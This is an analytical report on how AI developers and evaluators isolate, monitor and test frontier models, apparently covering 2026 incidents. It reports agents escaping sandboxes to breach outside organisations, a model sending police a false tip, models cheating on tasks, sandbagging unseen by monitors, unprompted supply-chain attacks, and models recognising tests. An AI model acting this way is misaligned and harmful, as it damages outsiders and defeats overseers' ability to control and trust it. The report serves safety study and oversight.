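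Adler was talking about disconnecting the data centre, which is much more disruptive than disconnecting the model. In an offline environment, researchers can still log in from their offices, but the agent has no permitted route to the internet. OpenAI announced this separation for all frontier training about a month after its engineer's complaint. The people who asked him to disconnect the models were therefore closer to the eventual policy than he suggested, although he was right that it would take much more than pulling out a cable.

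### Safety cases for training runs

The August rules set out protections but don't establish whether they are enough for a particular run. Safety cases are supposed to do that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment, so using them for a model that is still in training extends the method to an earlier stage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development.

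A simple safety case for a training run might begin with the claim that the model is very unlikely to affect any system outside the sandbox. Three smaller claims could support it: the barriers hold against a model of this ability, monitors detect most attempts to cross them, and staff can stop the run before an attempt causes harm. Each claim needs evidence. Red-teaming tests the barriers, replays of past incidents test the monitors, and drills show how quickly staff respond. If the evidence for one claim is weak, the developer knows which protection to improve before starting the run.

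OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026, while it was still working on a framework for them. The guidelines covered technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of incidents in which a model behaved against its developers' intentions. By 23 October, OpenAI had made large-scale red-teaming part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed securely, although by its own account these documents still fall short of full safety cases.

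Safety cases of this kind have two weaknesses. The company that wants to start the run also writes the argument for starting it and can choose the evidence. Outside assessors can help with this conflict of interest. The model also changes during training, so an argument that was sound at the start may be out of date a few weeks later, when the model has become better at finding flaws. Repeated red-teaming can help here, as long as the company is prepared to stop a run when the results get worse.

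### How AISI and Anthropic isolate their tests

AISI's toolkit is for evaluations rather than training, and anyone can use it. The institute built it because existing sandboxes were too limited for the tests it wanted to run. Some could run code securely but didn't let the agent use files or the internet. The toolkit works with Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, and offers three levels of complexity. Docker Compose, the simplest, lets testers set up a few connected environments quickly. Kubernetes handles larger simulations and starts or closes environments as demand changes. Proxmox runs high-risk tests in virtual machines, which isolate them more strongly.

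A written protocol helps testers choose between them. AISI currently worries most that an agent will damage infrastructure by accident, but it increasingly tests whether agents can deliberately escape, and those tests need stronger isolation. The institute has helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and Apollo Research adopt parts of the toolkit. With shared tools, each organisation doesn't have to build its own and many people can look for faults, but a fault in the common software could affect several organisations at once.

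The main difference from OpenAI is that AISI adjusts the sandbox's isolation to the risk of each evaluation and sometimes permits live internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, AISI deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 such access in one test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. This flexibility lets testers study behaviour that stricter isolation would prevent, but they must judge the risk correctly each time. A fixed minimum level of isolation is safer when the developer doesn't yet know what its model can do, as is usual in frontier training.

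Anthropic moved towards a fixed minimum during the autumn. In August it reported that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring tools. OpenAI similarly decided to clear its jobs one at a time.

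The October restriction on live internet access went further. Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others, according to The Tribune. It also updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. In tests, the updated tools blocked every case the company had reported. That result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and a new kind of behaviour would be harder to catch. UA.News adds that the company plans to move internal agents to central infrastructure with strong isolation, where it will check them more often. This would give the security team fewer systems to protect, though a mistake in the shared infrastructure would affect more agents.

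OpenAI's main rule on internet access applies to frontier training, while Anthropic's applies to internal evaluations. OpenAI also considers the live internet unnecessary for "most evaluation."

### What isolation costs developers

OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% for monitoring applies only to inference (running a model to produce output), not to adjusting the model's weights. The proportion varies a lot between jobs.

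Monitoring that adds 20% to the cost of inference adds less to the cost of a whole training run, because reinforcement learning also uses computing power to adjust the model. For example, monitoring adds about 14% to the total if inference accounts for 70% of the run, and 10% if it accounts for half. An evaluation consists almost entirely of inference, so monitoring adds nearly the full 20%.

Red-teaming uses computing power too. OpenAI's tests of its new restrictions used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million. Though large for a security test, that cost is small for a company that trains frontier models. The company would pay it again each time it repeated the tests at that scale.

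Staff time and delay are harder to price and may well cost more. Axios reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave security work to researchers who normally handle pretraining. Its product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. The cost of such a move includes both salaries and the lost value of products that the company doesn't build.

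Some of these costs should fall over time. A developer builds most of an offline environment once and then only has to maintain it, and engineers can go back to their old jobs when the security work is finished. Monitoring costs grow with the amount of inference, so they will stay high for as long as the developer runs capable models at scale, unless it finds cheaper ways to monitor them. If commercial pressure leads a developer to look for savings, it is therefore most likely to cut monitoring.

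### Who can stop and restart the work

Stopping a run is easier to authorise than restarting one. At OpenAI, the safety, security and research teams that receive a serious alert can pause the activity without first getting a senior executive's approval.

Larger decisions go to more senior people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The framework also requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. In November, OpenAI wrote that the advisory group "may" review the company's decisions about whether protections are sufficient at each stage. That wording leaves it unclear which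 decisions the group reviews.

OpenAI has explained what evidence it wants before a restart more clearly than who approves one. Its October statement makes safety cases part of the decision to proceed but doesn't specify who has to sign them. If live internet access is unnecessary only for "most" evaluations, some may still need it, and Engadget reports no procedure for granting it. OpenAI had a clearer rule for access to unreleased model weights by 2024. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that several people had to approve each grant of access, and that changes to infrastructure also needed more than one approval. The same rule would suit exceptions to network isolation, since it prevents a hurried or dishonest employee from opening a connection alone.

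AISI expects the senior officials responsible for an evaluation to decide with its technical leads, case by case, which precautions are needed. At Anthropic, each team that moved to security work had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous job. These criteria make it harder for a company to declare the work finished merely because it wants its engineers back.

Outsiders have had little say in restarts so far. OpenAI announced its restart of frontier training on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. METR will now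 assess alignment and monitoring at OpenAI, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro, which also reports that OpenAI's outside assessors can get access to its monitoring systems where their work requires it. The assessors can report what they find, but OpenAI still decides whether to continue.

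## How well have these sandboxes held?

In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be closed, and then broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI strengthened its defences after the worst of these cases, the July breach of Hugging Face, but another of its models got out of an offline training environment in September. The public record shows that sandboxes at leading companies were not reliable enough for the models inside them, but it is too incomplete to establish whether they are getting better or worse.

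### The incidents of 2026

Developers themselves supplied most of this record. It includes both escapes from closed environments and misuse of live internet access that a model had been given, so the table lists the isolation the developer intended.

| Date and developer | Intended isolation | Kind of failure | Who was affected | Time to disclosure | What the developer paused or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
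| April to July, Anthropic, with the contractor Irregular | No internet access | Misconfiguration | Three organisations | At least three months after the earliest breach, six days after Anthropic identified all three | Stopped all cyber evaluations, then paused higher-risk training for several weeks |
| May to July, OpenAI | No internet access, and no contact between agents on separate tasks | Flaws in a connected service, missed warnings | Hugging Face and accounts on four other services | Eight weeks after the first unintended internet access, about 10 days after agents entered Hugging Face | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold |
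| 20 September, OpenAI | Offline training environment | Misconfiguration | An outside chatbot service | Within 10 days | Stopped frontier training until 1 October |
| Notices sent by 26 September, OpenAI | Varied, and some runs had internet access | Weak restrictions, misuse of permitted access | More than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies | Varied, with the review still under way | Added technical and operational limits |
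| Reported 9 October, Anthropic | None, as the models were using the live web | Models exceeded the limits of their tasks | Several organisations, including US government agencies | About 12 weeks for a false tip to police | Restricted live internet access in internal evaluations |

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, while the company was training several research models. One of its teams noticed some of this behaviour in late May. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not understand that agents had been communicating and getting online. Staff closed a known weakness, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the cyber evaluations. By 8 July agents had found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw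 warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

Over the following days the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised its first alert three days later. By then, agents were also taking control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

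The breach led OpenAI to pause development for safety reasons for the first time, according to Fortune. Experts told the magazine that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI locked away the research model that had done most of the damage, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

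Anthropic's three breaches began with a simpler mistake, a misunderstanding with its contractor Irregular that left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises with fictional targets, which Irregular helped to run. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models attacked real organisations. In the worst case, they reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, harmful software that Claude had put online ran on 15 real systems.

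Nobody noticed these breaches when they happened. Anthropic found them after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review 141,006 old evaluation runs. It began the review on 23 July, stopped its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not detected anything.

Irregular also ran tests for Meta and Google. Anthropic's report covers only its own models, but a contractor that serves several developers can make the same mistake in all of their tests. Anthropic urged other laboratories to do similar reviews, and ETV Bharat names Google among the other companies affected by similar incidents.

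The September escape was much smaller than the July one, and OpenAI caught it much sooner. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that a research model used a configuration error to get online and contact an outside chatbot. The alert came within 15 minutes. In July, the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week before OpenAI's monitors flagged anything.

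### Tests with the internet left on

When a developer deliberately gives a model internet access, a bad action online is a failure of the model's conduct or of the limits on its task, not of the sandbox, which was never meant to block the connection.

AISI ran such a test in July, and 10 of its 122 runs, or 8%, contained unsanctioned actions. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, even if the runs were independent. The figure measures how often a model with access misbehaved under those conditions. It can't be used to estimate how often a model would escape from a closed environment.

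OpenAI's notices to outside organisations are harder to classify. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the agents went too far on these organisations' websites during training and testing. One of the Australian cases involved the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, OpenAI says that some models used internet access in unintended ways or lacked what it now considers the ideal restrictions. Some of these cases may be sandbox escapes, but many of the agents probably had permission to be online, so the total of more than 100 organisations is not a count of escapes. The Hugging Face case remains the most severe that OpenAI has found.

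The incidents that Anthropic reported in October also took place on the live web. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds, including sending a sensitive form and bypassing a restriction on data. Some occurred during ordinary internal use. The company judged that they had minimal real-world impact and were far less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

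One of them shows why the people affected may disagree. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, hinting that it had seen someone matching a description. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the government cases in late September and told the police in the week of 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A false tip does little damage to a computer system, but it can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

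### Repeated runs and shared causes

Because training involves so many runs, even a very low failure rate matters. If the chance of failure in one run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the sandbox fails once in 100,000 runs on average.

| Number of runs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | About 10% |
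| 100,000 | 1 | About 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% |

To keep the chance of any failure in a million runs below 1%, the developer would need a sandbox that fails about once in 100 million runs, which is 1,000 times better. Testing can hardly demonstrate such a low failure rate in advance. A developer who completes 100,000 runs without a failure can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a million further runs would produce about 30 failures.

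Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review, or about one in 23,500, led to unauthorised access to a real organisation. This is a rough figure and not a general failure rate for Anthropic's sandboxes, because the review covered only runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and counted only breaches of this kind. Four of the six runs also belonged to the same exercise.

Those four runs illustrate a weakness in the formula, which assumes that runs fail independently. A single misconfiguration can open the sandbox in every run of an exercise. In OpenAI's July incident, agents also shared their discoveries, so one agent's success made others more likely to succeed. When failures are linked like this, the chance of completing a million runs without a failure may be higher than the table suggests, but a failure will tend to involve many runs.

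A shared cause of failure can also cancel most of the benefit of a second layer. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 runs, independently of each other, both will fail together once in a million runs. If a shared cause, such as a faulty component in both layers, also defeats them together once in 10,000 runs, the joint failure rate rises to slightly more than 1 in 10,000, about 100 times the independent rate. Reducing each layer's own faults would barely help, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

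OpenAI's experience suggests that shared causes are common. Before July, many of its sandboxes relied on the same internal service for software packages, and that service had its own internet connection. In later tests, the company found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that several popular kinds of web software use. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security risk, but that no new version came out at the time. Two barriers that look separate can both contain a component like this, and a developer who doesn't know about the flaw has no reason to treat them as a single barrier.

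### Are models outgrowing their sandboxes?

There is good evidence that confinement is becoming harder as models improve. In July, OpenAI's agents got online through a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so installing published security fixes would not have stopped them. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model responsible and found that attempts to probe the environment's limits had become more frequent as training went on, and that training had rewarded some of them. Two months of extra security work did not prevent the September escape, and the company's red-teaming agents afterwards found more ways to leave sandboxes and reach the live internet.

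The same incidents can also look like engineering errors that developers can correct. Anthropic considers its breaches "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). Its models used an open connection and basic techniques, and checking the connection beforehand would have revealed the problem. OpenAI's evaluation was badly suited to persistent agents. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the breach. Giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible might have removed much of the pressure to cheat.

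More incidents also came to light because developers started looking. Anthropic's breaches had gone unnoticed since April and would probably have remained unknown without its review. A rise in reported incidents after July could reflect more searching rather than more escapes. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Later disclosures weaken that caution, although most came from the same two companies.

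Anthropic's explanation is a little too lenient toward its models. In all four runs of the most damaging exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it wasn't. Only the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that the target was real. That is encouraging for alignment training, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

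The two explanations are compatible. Engineers have always misconfigured systems, and most of these errors did little harm when the model inside could not find or use them. A more capable model can use more of the same errors to escape. Each error may be easy to correct once found, but the sandbox can still become less secure if models find errors faster than staff do.

On the evidence so far, OpenAI has become better at detecting escapes, but its ability to prevent them is still in doubt. The comparison between July and September rests on only two incidents, and the September model attempted much less. A better test would be to give each new model the same computing budget to attack the same sandbox and publish how often it got out. If that rate fell even as the models became more capable, it would show that containment was improving faster than their ability to escape.

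### Gaps in the public record

The most important missing figure is the total number of runs, broken down by month, model and type of environment. Five escapes in 10,000 runs would mean that a sandbox was nearly useless against a capable model, while five in a billion would be impressive. Anthropic's count of 141,006 runs covers one review of one kind of evaluation and does not include reinforcement learning, which involves far more runs.

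The number of incidents is uncertain too. OpenAI is still searching about 50 petabytes of data and says the work will take months. Some events may also be missing from the logs. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. There is no public evidence that agents used it, but its existence makes a clean log weaker evidence of good behaviour.

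Independent investigators have seen only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, on which they produced 91 pages. Their remit excluded the days when agents moved deeper into OpenAI's own network. It also excluded the missed warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging how the company ran its sandboxes. Anthropic has discussed a wider review with METR that would include all the transcripts of Anthropic's three breaches.

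Reports from the organisations affected could fill some of these gaps, but Anthropic has withheld their names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Many victims may not know that anything happened. A small business or a local government office is much less likely to notice an agent in its systems than Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team. Such organisations will usually depend on the developer to find and report the incident.

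## What can tests inside a sandbox show?

A sandbox test records what a model did with particular tools and instructions over a limited number of runs. Evaluators use this record to try to infer what the model can do, how it will behave elsewhere and whether its safeguards will hold. They can often show that a model has a dangerous ability, but showing that it will behave well outside the sandbox is much harder, because a test covers few situations and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

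| Kind of test | Usual set-up | What evaluators can infer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Safeguards off, with plenty of tools and computing power | A success shows that the model can do the task | A failure may come from a poor set-up, a small budget or deliberate underperformance |
| Conduct | A realistic task with an opportunity to misbehave | Misbehaviour shows that the model will act this way in some conditions | Good behaviour may not carry over to other situations |
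| Safeguards | Attackers try to get past refusals, filters or monitors | A successful attack reveals a weakness | A failed attack shows only that these attackers failed |

### Tests of ability

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI gave the models an objective but didn't tell them how to achieve it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

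These runs are strong evidence that the two models can plan and carry out a long attack without human guidance. They don't show that the models could defeat a well-defended company, because nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Since the models' safeguards were off, the runs also don't show whether an ordinary customer could get the same help. On the other hand, AISI thought the models might achieve more with better tools, a larger budget or a human partner.

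GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears, so a model that fails under one limit may succeed under a higher one. A model could also fail on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers instructed Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This makes a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, though it doesn't mean Astra underperforms unprompted.

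### When a model cheats

Cheating can make an ability test almost impossible to score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual method, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

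None of the three treatments measures the model's true ability. A model that cheats might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving it out removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

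METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based that judgement on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The experiment provides stronger evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules of a task to get a better score.

In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests, though more capable models did not consistently cheat more. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a result, which is difficult when a developer wants an answer within days.

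### Tests of conduct

In a test of conduct, evaluators give the model an opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does. AISI did this with a pre-release version of Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were difficult, earlier attempts had supposedly failed, and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models generated made-up responses to every command, so Astra could not affect any real system.

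GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Such an attack inserts harmful code into software that a target relies on. Here, that software was outside the exercise, and nobody had asked the models to attack it. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

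How often Astra showed this behaviour depended heavily on its instructions. OpenAI reports that in AISI's test, it happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is well below 29.2%, but the two figures may describe different sets of runs or count different actions, so the exact rate is uncertain.

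AISI's simulation shows that Astra will sometimes attack outsiders without being asked, and that clear limits greatly reduce this without eliminating it. It can't show how often Astra would do so in real life. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the danger is smaller than 29.2% suggests. But models can get this wrong, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it persuaded itself that the real internet was a simulation. The same problem weakens the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, since Astra may have attacked more often partly because it was better at spotting the simulation.

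Another test reversed the two models' ranking. OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in more than half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI did not train Astra on copies of this test, though its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra seems to have learned to leave one kind of forbidden target alone while attacking another. Either test alone would have misled a developer about which model was safer in general.

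### Tests of safeguards

The results of safeguard tests depend on how skilled and persistent the attackers are. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, tried to redirect Astra with harmful instructions hidden in material such as web pages. With safeguards on, an attacker who made 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, each would have only about a 0.6% chance of success. A defence that stops almost every individual attack can therefore still fail fairly often against someone who keeps trying.

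Evaluators also need to know which safeguards were on during a test. OpenAI's tests of whether users' prompts can get past Astra's refusals leave out the classifiers in the public product, so they measure one layer of protection. Results can also go out of date. Earlier tests could not have included the automated technique that AISI introduced in February 2026, which defeated some of the best-defended systems.

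### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose evaluators run a test 300 times and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or roughly 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. For large numbers of runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

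| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 100 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | About 1 |

Few tests of conduct are large enough to reach the lower rows. One of the largest is OpenAI's deployment simulation, which used 54,218 past internal coding tasks. OpenAI kept the earlier part of each conversation and had Astra produce a new final turn with simulated tools. An automatic monitor then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4.

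The monitor flagged no cases at level 4, which means misbehaviour as part of a broader plan, so the upper bound on the rate is about 55 per million tasks. It flagged 34 cases at level 3, which covers actions such as deleting data without approval. That is about 630 per million tasks, with a 95% range of roughly 430 to 880. GPT-5.6 Sol had 73 level 3 flags on the same tasks.

These bounds assume that the monitor catches every failure. If it catches only half, 300 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 2%. OpenAI's monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misconduct there. The bounds also assume that future tasks resemble the ones in the test, which extra runs cannot ensure.

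### Why a limited preview adds evidence

A limited preview lets the developer observe tasks its staff did not think of. Suppose a model never fails on the kinds of task that make up 95% of real use, but fails 2% of the time on the other 5%. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. If the sandbox contains only the first group, the developer would not see a failure however many tests it ran. In 3,000 uses by preview customers with a normal mix of tasks, the developer would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

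Real work also involves incomplete instructions, old files and unusual permissions, which are hard to reproduce in a test. OpenAI treats its simulation mainly as evidence about internal use, because customers' tasks differ from its employees'. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misconduct whenever customers use it with tools, which makes it possible to check whether the simulation's results also hold for customers' use.

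A failure during a preview can harm a real customer. Preview customers are also a poor sample of the public, because the developer has selected them and few will try to misuse the model. A preview with few reported problems is therefore better evidence about accidents than about malicious use. The developer still needs skilled attackers to test how well the safeguards work against hostile users.

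### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It can distort results in either direction, because the model may behave well when it expects someone to grade it, or carelessly when it thinks its actions have no consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked the models to classify them. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real-use transcript, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

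The models in this experiment were prompted to look for tests. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit on how well models would detect tests unprompted, if the models answered honestly. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may differ from a company's actual traffic.

Other researchers count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite an increase from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that reasoning about grading and oversight also became more common over the development of OpenAI's o3 family of models. In its experiments, those models rarely went on to make a choice they recognised as against the grader's stated preference, while the later GPT-5.5 did so markedly more often. A model can think about a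 test without acting on that thought, and the result changes only if it acts.

How often models say they are being tested varies widely between tests. Apollo Research found that Astra did so in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its own tests, but treats them as a lower bound because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

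In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra so often recognised that it was in a test and Apollo had only three days for its work.

METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. METR warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might simply have become better at hiding it. Astra misbehaved less in most of OpenAI's tests and was also harder to monitor, which fits this warning, but better alignment training could also explain the improvement. When OpenAI left out the simulated tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about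 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Stated awareness of being tested is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but this comparison can't rule out unstated awareness.

### Realism against safety

Evaluators can make a test harder for a model to recognise by giving it real tools and access, but this also lets it do real damage, as happened when agents in AISI's July test took unsanctioned actions online. OpenAI explains that AISI had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools and work more like human attackers. AISI did not explicitly tell the agents what they were allowed to do online, and it considers this a possible cause of the incident. The test was realistic enough to reveal this behaviour, but some of the harm fell on outsiders.

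A closed sandbox is safer, but a model may be able to tell that it is in one. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide identifying details. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Replaying past work in a simulation, as OpenAI did with Astra, is a compromise. The simulation could not harm anyone, and it was fairly convincing. When OpenAI asked another model to pick out the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, the model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time; random guessing would give about 50%. But the simulation covered only the last turn of each conversation, so it could miss misconduct that develops over days of work.

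### Agents that cannot be tested safely

Michael Cohen and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that some future systems will be impossible to test both safely and informatively. They were concerned with agents that can plan strategically and act over long periods. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre, explains that to find out whether such an agent would try to escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity. If the opportunity is real, the agent may succeed. If it is fake and the agent realises this, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with a real one.

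Cohen and colleagues concluded that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them. Their argument applies to any agent that would benefit from avoiding human control, can plan ahead and can tell a real opportunity from a fake one, even if the agent isn't hostile from the start.

The best reply is that testers have options between a fully real opportunity and an obvious fake. They can give an agent small real powers whose misuse they could repair, or plant opportunities that it can't reliably distinguish from real ones. They can also test weaker versions first and stop if misconduct increases. And they can study a model's internals as well as its behaviour. Li and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers found signals of test awareness inside models and changed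 the models' behaviour by altering those signals. Testers could use this method to suppress an agent's awareness of a test and see whether it still behaves well.

The reply is persuasive for current models. Sandbox tests in 2026 exposed much misconduct, including by models that suspected a test, and most of the tests harmed nobody. The reply is less persuasive for the agents Cohen and colleagues had in mind. Newer models are better at recognising tests, and evidence from a weaker version is useful only if the stronger one behaves similarly. The methods for altering a model's awareness would also have to work on an agent that plans far better than the models researchers developed them on.

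## How is a model released in stages?

A developer can release a model in stages by publishing a weaker version first, giving access to only some users, leaving out some functions, or putting stronger safeguards on the public version than on the one for vetted users. Most staged releases combine several of these methods. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used them for models that can break into well-defended software. While the strongest models were restricted, software makers repaired serious flaws and OpenAI tightened its safeguards. OpenAI also cancelled one release. Most of the evidence that staged release made anyone safer comes from the two companies.

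### Four things a developer can hold back

| Held back at first | What the developer can learn | What it can prevent | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
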